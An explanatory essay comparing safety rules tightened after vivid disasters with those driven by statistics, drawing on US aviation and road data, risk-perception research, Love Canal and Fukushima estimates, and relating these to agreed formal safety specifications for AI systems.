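# Tightening safety rules after vivid disasters or on accumulated statistics, and what this means for AI safety specifications

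## What does it mean to tighten a safety rule after a disaster, or on statistics?

Governments sometimes tighten safety rules after a single accident, and sometimes after analysts find from years of data that a harm is more common than people thought. American transport has examples of both kinds of harm. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, calls it the deadliest plane crash on US soil since 2001. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, estimates in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) that 36,640 people died on American roads that same year. On average, as many people died on the roads every 16 hours as died in the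 collision.

In November 2026 officials took up both harms within a week of each other. On the 17th, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that Congress had agreed to require civilian aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. Lawmakers had yet to settle the provisions for military aircraft or pass the bill. On the 24th, NHTSA proposed giving most carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a standard for automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras and radar to stop a car when the driver does not. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report, cites the agency's earlier estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The rule backed by bereaved families moved forward while the rule against the larger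 harm faced a delay, though the details of both rules complicate this contrast.

### The two routes

Tightening a safety rule means making it stricter, whether by lowering a limit, widening the rule's scope or adding a duty. A salient disaster can prompt this. Such a disaster is a single event vivid enough to hold public and political attention, whatever its share of total harm. Psychologists attribute part of its influence to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

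The statistical route starts from harm that shows up only in aggregate, so analysts need both a count of harms and a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. NHTSA divides road deaths by miles driven and gets 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. Without a measure of exposure, a falling count could mean only that people drove less. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports that deaths fell 2.5 percent in the first half of 2026 while miles driven rose 0.8 percent.

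Real rules often mix the two. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, but the Federal Aviation Administration had not adopted it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Investigators had made the case for the equipment some seventeen years before the collision, and the crash added the political push. People who defend making rules after disasters can fairly point to cases like this, because without the 67 deaths the recommendation might still be pending.

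### What an agreed AI safety specification is

A safety specification for an AI system is a written, checkable statement of what the system must not do, or may do only below a stated probability. It becomes an agreed specification when several parties, such as rival developers or governments, accept it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous systems supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. The guarantee has three parts, one of which is the safety specification.

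One part is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. Another is the safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. The last is a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

Formally, the AI's policy π is its way of choosing actions given everything it has observed and done so far. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), such as the probability that the system injures somebody. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set, such as everything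 below one in a million.

All of this holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in ten thousand per step and a thousand steps, that bound is about 90 percent, a much weaker guarantee than the word "proof" suggests. They therefore want monitors that check for signs that the model no longer fits the world, and a backup system that can take over safely when it doesn't.

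The framework suits agreements between parties who distrust each other, since each can read the specification and check the certificate for itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which states could ratify partly because they could verify each other's conduct. They also say the risk criteria in the specification should ideally come from collective deliberation. Revising an agreed specification therefore requires reopening the agreement, not just making a technical change.

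The approach is still a research programme. Engineers already write specifications for robots and flight controllers, but a rule that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice is far harder to formalise, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the idea under Dalrymple's direction. In November 2025 it dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems, because general frontier models had improved faster than expected, and turned to expanding the range of mathematical tools (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes software that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work.

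### One hazard, three different revisions

A new hazard can reveal a fault in the world model, the numerical limit or the scope of the rule. The self-driving car, an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, illustrates the difference. Suppose the parties have agreed on a limit of one collision per million miles, and a verifier has certified that the car meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which could undermine such an assessment. Suppose these drivers begin to cut in closer.

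If the modellers assumed more cautious drivers, the world model is now wrong and should be corrected. The limit can stay the same, though the car may no longer meet it.

The limit can also be too loose even when the model is accurate. One collision per million miles allows one collision a year for a trial fleet that drives a million miles a year. NHTSA's figures imply that Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and a fleet that drove that much would be allowed about 3.3 million collisions a year. The parties might reasonably want a lower limit as the fleet grows.

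Scope is a separate matter. Suppose the car brakes hard when somebody cuts in, and two vehicles behind it run into each other without touching it. If the rule covers only collisions in which the car itself takes part, it doesn't cover this harm, and improving the model or lowering the limit won't change that.

Confusing these repairs can make a rule stricter without making the road safer. If the model is at fault and the parties respond by cutting the limit tenfold, the verifier will test the car against the stricter limit in the same faulty model of traffic, and may well pass it. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, similarly warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, since errors can pass into decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sketches agents that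 would detect and correct deviations from their specifications as they learn. Such methods might one day repair the model, but they could not choose the limit or the scope, which depend on what people are willing to accept.

Legislators face the same choice among repairs. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* explains that the Senate's first bill after the Washington collision would have closed a loophole that lets the Defense Department fly certain aircraft domestically without the locator technology. Closing the loophole would change the rule's scope, while requiring airliners to carry ADS-B In adds a duty.

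### Three ways for a rule to go wrong

A rule can be too strict for the evidence behind it, as critics say of Germany's nuclear phase-out after the Fukushima accident. To judge this, we can ask how far the evidence should have moved a careful person's estimate of the risk, and whether the revision makes sense only if the estimate moved much further. World airline figures for 2025 show how easily an estimate can move too far. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board, up from 244 the year before, yet the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights. IATA's measure of fatality risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17. According to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026), two crashes, an Air India flight and the jet at Washington, accounted for over 77 percent of the deaths. IATA's director general remarks in Transportation Today's *Airline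 accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026) that flying is now so safe that a single accident "moves the global data". A regulator who concluded that the danger had tripled would be relying heavily on a rise from seven fatal accidents to eight. The kind of accident also matters, because one crash that exposes a way of failing that nobody had modelled can justify a large change of belief.

A rule can also address the wrong cause. Investigators check for this by reconstructing the chain of events and asking where the new rule would have broken it. On the Washington collision, CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the NTSB found the probable cause in helicopter routes and separation requirements, and also that ADS-B In aboard the jet could have prevented the accident. The helicopter was flying without the system that broadcasts an aircraft's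 position. A law requiring only ADS-B In displays in cockpits would have added a useful barrier but left the badly placed routes unchanged. The House bill also addressed routes, but the NTSB at first judged that it fell short of the board's 50 recommendations and accepted it only after it was amended.

The remaining fault is having no rule where harm is large, and the test for it is to compare rules by cost per harm prevented. NHTSA put the cost of the braking standard at $354 million a year. Divided by 360 lives, that is just under $1 million per death prevented, without counting the 24,000 injuries also prevented. Suppose the locator mandate would prevent one collision like Washington's every twenty years, or an average of 3.4 deaths a year. To match the braking standard, it would have to cost no more than about $3.3 million a year. Equipping a national fleet would very likely cost more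 than that, although the equipment should prevent some smaller collisions too. The locator mandate could still be a good rule, since a measure can cost several times as much per life and be worth having, but the comparison suggests that if one of the two rules has to wait, it should not be the braking standard.

That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Carmakers have challenged the standard in court because they consider it practically impossible to meet with available technology. Twenty of them had already fitted automatic braking to at least 95 percent of their vehicles by the end of 2023, so the standard's benefit would come from better braking than cars now have. A large number of deaths also doesn't prove that a rule is missing. Those 360 lives are about one percent of annual road deaths, while Potter notes that roughly 30 percent of the deaths in 2024 involved a drunk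 driver, and automatic braking doesn't stop people from driving drunk. To justify a rule, the harm has to be large and there has to be an affordable way to reduce it.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Anyone deciding whether to act on uncertain evidence can make two errors: a false alarm, which is acting on a hazard that does not exist, and a missed hazard, which is failing to act on one that does. Automatic brakes make both errors. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, lists complaints of heavy trucks braking for an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a curve, and sometimes stopping dead in the lane. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that NHTSA's tests of 2025 cars found that the systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. An engineer can make the system more sensitive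 so that it brakes for more pedestrians at dusk, but with the same sensors and software it will also brake for more shadows.

A body that revises rules is in the same position. Imagine one that watches a fleet of self-driving cars for a million miles. A safe fleet would have one collision on average over that distance and a hazardous fleet three, but actual counts scatter around those averages. If the scatter follows the Poisson distribution, the usual description of rare and independent events, the body faces these odds:

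| The body tightens the rule at | Chance of a false alarm if the fleet is safe | Chance of a missed hazard if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more collisions | 26% | 20% |
| 3 or more collisions | 8% | 42% |
| 4 or more collisions | 2% | 65% |

Each step down the table reduces one kind of error and increases the other. More evidence can reduce both. Over ten million miles, the averages become 10 and 30 collisions, and a body that acts at 19 will raise a false alarm less than 1 percent of the time and miss the hazard about 1.3 percent of the time. But gathering ten times the evidence may take ten times as long, and the hazard, if it is real, will do harm throughout.

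For a given body of evidence, an authority should set its threshold for tightening a rule by weighing the harm from a missed hazard against the harm from a false alarm. If a missed hazard could be irreversible, it should accept many false alarms. This trade-off assumes that the authority uses one threshold. An authority that revises its rules after a single vivid crash but lets a diffuse harm continue for decades before acting is using two, and can make both errors at once. It could reduce the total harm from its mistakes without any new evidence by requiring somewhat more evidence after a vivid case and somewhat less when the evidence is statistical.

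## Why do vivid disasters move the people who set safety rules?

Many authorities demand less evidence to act after a vivid accident than to act on a diffuse harm, though few would choose to do so. This happens because officials and legislators judge danger much as other people do, and they answer to a public that is often frightened of the same few things.

### Judging danger by what comes to mind

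Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. They pointed out that it works well most of the time, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But other things affect recall too, and in experiments with 877 people they found that relying on the heuristic led to systematic errors, for instance about how common certain classes of words are.

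*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the classic study of how people judge the frequency of causes of death. It formed 106 pairs from 41 causes with known yearly tolls, and asked people which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what factor. The participants were 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers regarded as among the best-informed citizens of Eugene, Oregon. Most people chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but some mistakes were very large. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke.

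In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told about 40 people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the annual deaths from each of the other causes. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme guesses.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
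| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but respondents thought it killed less than a fifth as many. They also underestimated emphysema relative to homicide and, by a much larger margin, stroke relative to accidents. Another error had little to do with drama. Respondents overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so they put even homicide at less than half its real toll.

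The local newspaper gave homicide nearly seven times as much space as all diseases together, although disease killed about ninety times as many people. This fits the availability explanation but doesn't prove that the newspaper caused the students' errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledge that students also tend to know few people who have had strokes.

Warning people about the bias did not help. The researchers showed a new group 19 pairs that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked for better ones. The 29 people who also read an explanation of how publicity and vividness distort such judgments improved 53.8 percent of the answers, compared with 52.4 percent for the 27 who did not read it. Moving the answers up or down at random would have improved about half of them. An agency that wants its staff to rank hazards correctly should therefore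 give them the actual figures for each hazard instead of warning them about the bias.

### Dread, and losing sight of the odds

Accurate figures may have little effect on someone who is afraid. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that strong emotion makes people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They call this probability neglect, and cite an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. As the chance rose from 1 percent to 99 percent, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the $20 loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

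Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked Harvard law students a question closer to regulation: how much would they pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water? When the cancer was described plainly, students would pay an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. When the description called the cancer gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $250 and $212.

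Taken at face value, the second pair of numbers implies that cutting the dreaded risk by nine tenths is worth about $38 to these students, while removing the last tenth is worth $212. People who value safety this way will see little point in tightening a safety limit but strong reason to ban the hazard.

The exact amounts deserve little weight because each group had between 13 and 20 students. In another of their experiments, students said how much they would want to be paid to accept an electric shock after class. The median was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 percent chance of happening. Zeckhauser and Sunstein found no significant difference and took this as support for probability neglect. But the average demand was $1,283 for the certain shock and $661 for the unlikely one, and with only 12 people in one group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence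 better supports the claim that fear makes people less sensitive to probability than the claim that it makes them ignore probability entirely.

Officials can take credit for acting against a feared hazard and expect blame if they don't. Three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration proposed cutting the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the new limit, then reinstated it after a public outcry. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite an estimate that compliance would cost a household 86 cents a year in the largest water districts and $163 in some of the smallest. They suggest that cost-benefit analysis would favour a much stricter limit in large districts than in small ones.

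### When the precaution is the danger

Precautions against a dreaded risk can expose people to a larger one. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein think almost certainly raised their risk of dying. They also argue that long airport searches could cause more deaths than they prevent if they lead travellers to drive instead of fly.

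Researchers could look for such deaths after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because many Americans stopped flying. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, compared fatal crashes in the following months with those in the same months of earlier years, and attributed the excess to people who drove instead. This method depends on a good estimate of how many people would have died on the roads anyway. With a yearly toll like that of 2025, a 2 percent error in that estimate changes the answer by more than 700 deaths.

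People must also have driven enough extra miles to account for the deaths. At the 2025 death rate per mile, a thousand extra deaths would require about 90 billion extra miles, or nearly 3 percent of what Americans drive in a year. The figure would be higher if people did the extra driving on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads. Later researchers have disputed the size of the effect, and some attribute part of the rise in deaths to stress after the attacks. The claim that switching from flying to driving increased deaths is easier to defend than any particular total, because a long trip is more dangerous by car than by airliner.

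### How alarm spreads

Millions of people can come to fear the same waste dump in the same year, which individual psychology doesn't explain. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) attributes this shared fear to how people respond to each other.

Suppose a newspaper reports that chemicals are leaking from a buried dump, and a few residents say they are frightened. A neighbour who knows nothing about chemicals assumes they have good reason and becomes frightened too. Another neighbour has doubts, but everyone around her is worried about their children and she would look callous if she spoke up, so she keeps quiet or joins in. The next person hears only alarm and can't tell that some of it is fake. As more people speak, everyone can recall more talk of danger, so the danger seems more likely, and sceptics become harder to find. Kuran and Sunstein call this process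 an availability cascade.

Everyone involved may be acting sensibly, since people who know little have good reason to learn from others, and most people care what their neighbours think of them. But because most believers are relying on each other, their number soon becomes a very poor measure of the evidence.

Very small differences among people can also determine whether alarm spreads. Kuran and Sunstein build on earlier work that includes Mark Granovetter's threshold model. In a simple case of that model, a town has a hundred residents, each of whom will voice alarm once a certain number of others have. One needs nobody else, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first resident speaks, which sets off the next, and eventually all hundred are alarmed. A second town has the same dump and almost the same residents, but the person who needed one other now needs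 two. The first resident speaks and nobody follows, so the second town won't demand a law, while the first will.

Activists try to start cascades and keep them going. Kuran and Sunstein call such activists availability entrepreneurs, a term that also covers companies and politicians who publicise striking cases for their own ends. Many believe what they say, since they too hear mostly from people who agree with them.

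### Love Canal

The main example in Kuran and Sunstein is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were then built. After years of heavy rain the canal overflowed in 1976, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings but said the levels were not threatening.

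Residents were not reassured. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door, led the homeowners' association and urged people to report every symptom to their doctors. When the health department presented studies that showed no sign of leukaemia, it didn't explain the numbers, and residents told each other they meant nothing. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs took this precaution as evidence of a wider danger, and asked what the dump would do to everybody else if it could hurt them. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

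In 1980 somebody leaked a study before EPA scientists could review it. The study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Scientists later rejected the study as flawed, and a panel Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but these conclusions had little influence. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

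Kuran and Sunstein regard this as a costly error, and cite a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples that found no evidence of contamination. But that study came two years after Congress had acted, and when officials measured carcinogens in people's basements in 1978, no follow-up studies existed. On the residents' health, Kuran and Sunstein rely on a catalogue of "unfounded health scares" by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group with a strong view on the matter. Superfund also covers dumps all over the country, so the law could have been worthwhile even if this dump was harmless. Kuran and Sunstein answer this last objection with an analysis by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who found the risk from hazardous waste sites almost negligible compared with more basic health risks.

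Experts have publicly disputed another of Kuran and Sunstein's cases, the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. David Rall and Philip Landrigan nevertheless argued in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the campaign against Alar was based on solid science. Kuran and Sunstein mention this disagreement in a footnote and say elsewhere that their theory does not depend on any one example.

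That is fair as a defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often cascades lead to bad rules, because Kuran and Sunstein picked cases that illustrate their argument. They admit that they use vivid stories to exploit their readers' availability heuristic. They also accept that campaigns that set off cascades can make a complacent public attend to real problems it has ignored, and that the same social pressure can silence people who warn of a real danger.

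### What an accident does to a legislature

Alarmed people demand action, but someone still has to propose a rule. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. In John Kingdon's account of how governments choose what to work on, problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently. Specialists may refine a proposal for years with little hope of a vote. When an accident then sends legislators looking for something to do, people with a finished proposal have an advantage, because public attention usually fades before anyone can write a good bill from scratch.

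Thomas Birkland, who compared the politics that followed several kinds of disaster, noted that officials and the public learn of a vivid disaster at the same time. This makes it harder for an agency or an industry to keep the issue quiet, and easier for groups that had been losing the argument to get a hearing. Any change in policy then depends partly on whether an organised group is ready to push for it.

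Love Canal fits this account well. As Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge, the EPA was already drafting an ambitious law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978, which got the law through Congress. The locator equipment that Congress took up after the Washington collision had been on the investigators' list since 2008. In both cases the vivid event explains the timing of the law better than its content. This weakens the charge that panic produces such laws, though an old proposal isn't necessarily a good one, and legislators in a hurry may not check whether it addresses the accident they are responding to.

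Safeguards adopted after a disaster can fail to address its cause, as happened after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Rumours of a bomb or a missile spread quickly. Kuran and Sunstein say there are indications that the responsible officials did not believe the rumours but feared that denying them would seem callous. Within 45 days of being created, a White House commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism. President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month, at an estimated direct cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a fuel tank had exploded, most likely because of an electrical fault. The safeguards might have helped against a terrorist attack, but they did nothing to prevent another explosion of this kind.

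### What death counts leave out

Kuran and Sunstein would insulate civil servants more from public pressure. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study of causes of death, is more sympathetic to the public. He argues that when people call something risky, they consider how many deaths it causes, but also whether those exposed chose the risk and can control it, whether the risk is shared fairly, and whether it could lead to a catastrophe or harm future generations. When Slovic and his colleagues asked different groups to rate the risks of various activities and technologies, students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power riskiest, while experts rated it much lower. Slovic thinks the groups disagreed partly because they defined risk differently.

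Kuran and Sunstein accept much of this. They write that ordinary people are not "functionaries seeking to maximize life-years", and that informed democratic judgments may reasonably depart from the numbers. The dispute is about how much of the public's reaction such values can explain.

An experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, shows how hard it is to separate values from mistakes. People saw a much greater threat in radiation from nuclear waste than in an identical risk from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. The source of the radiation affected their reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the radiation came from nuclear waste, people were no less worried by odds of one in a million than by odds ten times as high. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think that outrage kept people from paying attention to probability.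 But in a footnote they also offer an explanation closer to Slovic's, that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, in an amount that hardly depends on the odds. If a company buries waste beside your house without asking, it has wronged you in much the same way whether the risk is small or very small.

This defence doesn't explain all of the findings. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people only whether accidents or stroke kills more Americans, so views about fairness can't explain why people chose accidents. Such views also can't explain why the vivid description of a cancer made students less sensitive to the odds, because the source of the arsenic was the same in both versions.

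A legislature can correct the factual errors and still respect the values. It could decide that a death from an imposed risk should count as much as three deaths from a chosen one, publish that weight, and apply it to an accurate count. It could also count fear as a harm. Zeckhauser and Sunstein allow that some airport screening may be worthwhile because it reassures people, as mounted police do at night even if patrol cars catch more criminals. But the safeguards that followed TWA 800 did not address exploding fuel tanks, and no weighting of deaths or fear would have changed that.

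## How much should one disaster change an estimate of risk?

Whether an authority has overreacted to an accident depends on how much the accident should have changed its estimate of the risk. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives an answer that depends heavily on what people knew before the accident.

### Why one event may change little

A well-known argument holds that a single dramatic event should hardly change anyone's mind. One example is the question of whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Suppose that before 2020 somebody thought the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic was equally likely to be 33 percent or 10 percent per decade. Their forecast for the next decade would be the average, 21.5 percent.

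If a leak then causes a pandemic, the probability of the 33 percent hypothesis rises from 50 to 77 percent, because the event was 3.3 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other. The forecast for the following decade rises to about 28 percent. If the decade instead passes with no such pandemic, the hypothesis's probability falls from 50 to 43 percent and the forecast falls to about 20 percent.

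Someone who would ban dangerous virus research at a forecast risk of 28 percent would probably also want to ban it at 20 percent, and so had good reason to want the ban before the pandemic. If the ban would halve the risk, it is worth having when it costs less than half the forecast risk multiplied by the harm of a pandemic. That limit is 10.8 percent of the harm before the leak and 13.8 percent after it, so the leak changes the right decision only if the cost of the ban lies between those two figures.

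People who argue this way allow exceptions, such as when a terrorist group has changed its methods and old figures no longer describe it, or when an event happens that a person's model had almost ruled out. They also accept that a disaster is a good time to campaign for a rule, even if their estimate of the risk stays the same, because everyone who already wanted the rule can see that the others are ready to act.

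Critics reply that most people had no estimate before the disaster. Someone who has never thought about laboratory leaks may vaguely assume that scientists are careful. We could represent this as 90 percent confidence that the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 per decade and 10 percent confidence that it is 33 percent. This person's forecast is 3.4 percent before a leak and 32 percent after one. They should become nearly ten times as worried, which brings them close to someone who was already worried. The first argument is therefore bad advice for a public or legislature that has ignored a hazard, though it is good advice for experts who have studied it.

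An event can also change the danger itself. A successful attack may inspire imitators, and airlines may fit stronger cockpit doors after a hijacking. The earlier record is then a poor guide to future risk, which may be higher or lower than before.

### How much evidence stands behind an estimate

Risk analysts have a simple rule for how much to change an estimate after a disaster. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, set it out for reactors. They assume that accidents follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown average rate per year of operation, and they describe the analyst's beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*.

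With these parameters, the analyst reasons as if she had already seen *a* accidents in *b* years of operation, so her estimate is *a*/*b*. She then adds new accidents to *a* and new years of operation to *b*. After one accident in *t* further years, her estimate is (*a* + 1)/(*b* + *t*).

Two hypothetical agencies each estimate the risk from the plants they regulate at 1 accident in 10,000 years of operation. One bases its estimate on a long record, equivalent to 5 accidents in 50,000 years. The other relies mostly on its engineers' judgment, which it gives no more weight than a record of 0.1 accidents in 1,000 years. Each then observes its plants for 500 years of operation, or five calendar years for a hundred plants.

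| Estimated accidents per 10,000 years | Well-measured risk (*a* = 5, *b* = 50,000) | Poorly measured risk (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After 500 years without an accident | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| After 500 years with one accident | 1.19 | 7.3 |
| After 500 more years with a second accident | 1.37 | 10.5 |

One accident raises the first agency's estimate by about a fifth and multiplies the second's by about seven, although both had published the same number. The accident raises *a* from five to six at the first agency and from 0.1 to 1.1 at the second. That is an elevenfold increase in the second agency's *a*, but the extra years of exposure limit the increase in its estimate to about sevenfold. An accident should change an estimate more when the risk has been poorly measured. A second accident raises the second agency's estimate by only another 43 percent, because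 by then the agency has some experience.

The rule counts each accident once, however many people it kills. The world's airlines have a long record, so they are much closer to the first agency than to the second. A developer of a new technology is usually closer to the second.

The rule also tempts people to misstate, after an accident, how well the risk was understood beforehand, claiming total ignorance to justify drastic action or good knowledge to justify none. An agency could prevent much of this argument by publishing *a* and *b* along with its estimate before an accident happens. Nobody had settled these values for nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the estimates made afterward differ enormously.

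### What Fukushima did to the estimates

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used four models to estimate the worldwide rate of core melts per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), with and without counting this accident.

| Model | Core melts per million reactor-years, before | After | Change |
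|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, accident record only | 618 | 667 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, record combined with a 1990 US safety study | 407 | 439 | up 8% |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 9.7 | 32 | 3.3 times as high |
| Recent years count most | 44 | 1,950 | 44 times as high |

The model that includes the American study uses the gamma rule. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted the study as 1 accident in 10,000 reactor-years. By 2010 reactors worldwide had had nine core melts in roughly 14,600 reactor-years. That brought *a*, the accident count, to 10, so one more accident could not change the estimate much. They counted Fukushima as a single accident. Counting its three reactors separately would raise the estimate by 28 percent.

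The other two models produce much larger increases because they assume that reactors have changed. Most core melts happened early in the industry's history, when few reactors existed. The model in which safety improves by about 11 percent a year therefore gives a very low rate for 2010, so a new accident raises the estimate more. In the last model, old evidence loses about 19 percent of its weight every year. By 2010 the nine earlier core melts together counted for about 2.5 percent of one new accident, so Fukushima changes the estimate almost as much as it would if no reactor had melted before.

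Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the last model and argue that Fukushima offset decades of apparent progress. They report a tenfold increase in their abstract, but their figures imply a 44-fold increase. At the new rate, a world fleet of 433 reactors would have nearly one core melt a year. The size of the jump is suspect because the model gives almost no weight to Chernobyl, so any later accident would raise its estimate sharply.

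The constant-rate models imply that about two or three core melts should occur worldwide per decade, but no commercial reactor had one in the ten years after Fukushima. This is only weak evidence for the model with a falling rate, because a decade without a core melt could be due to luck or to repairs that operators made because of Fukushima. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, also report that the choice of model depends on what counts as an accident. The simpler models assume that accidents are independent, and this assumption fails once the data include less serious events as well as major disasters.

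Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the cost of 174 nuclear incidents and accidents since 1946, counting each death as $6 million. They put the current rate of events that cost over $20 million at 2 or 3 per thousand reactors per year. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total cost.

Wheatley and colleagues found that, among nuclear accidents since 1980 that cost more than 20 million dollars, the chance of a cost above *x* million is roughly (*x*/20)^−α, with α about 0.55. Under this formula, accidents at least ten times as costly are more than a quarter as common, so a few very large accidents account for most of the total cost. After adjusting the formula to make the largest accidents more likely, they estimated a 1.3 percent chance per year of a loss as large as Fukushima's, or an even chance of one within 50 years.

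That estimate is fragile, and they acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty". Earlier studies had put α between 0.6 and 0.8. If α is 0.7 rather than 0.55, a loss the size of Fukushima's ($170 billion in SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*) becomes nearly four times rarer. In the journal version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) lengthened the period for an even chance to between 60 and 150 years, without accounting for any improvements made since Fukushima. Their measure of damage also includes evacuation and clean-up, so it depends partly on how a government responds. If officials evacuate more people than necessary, the accident will look larger in the data.

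### When the model left something out

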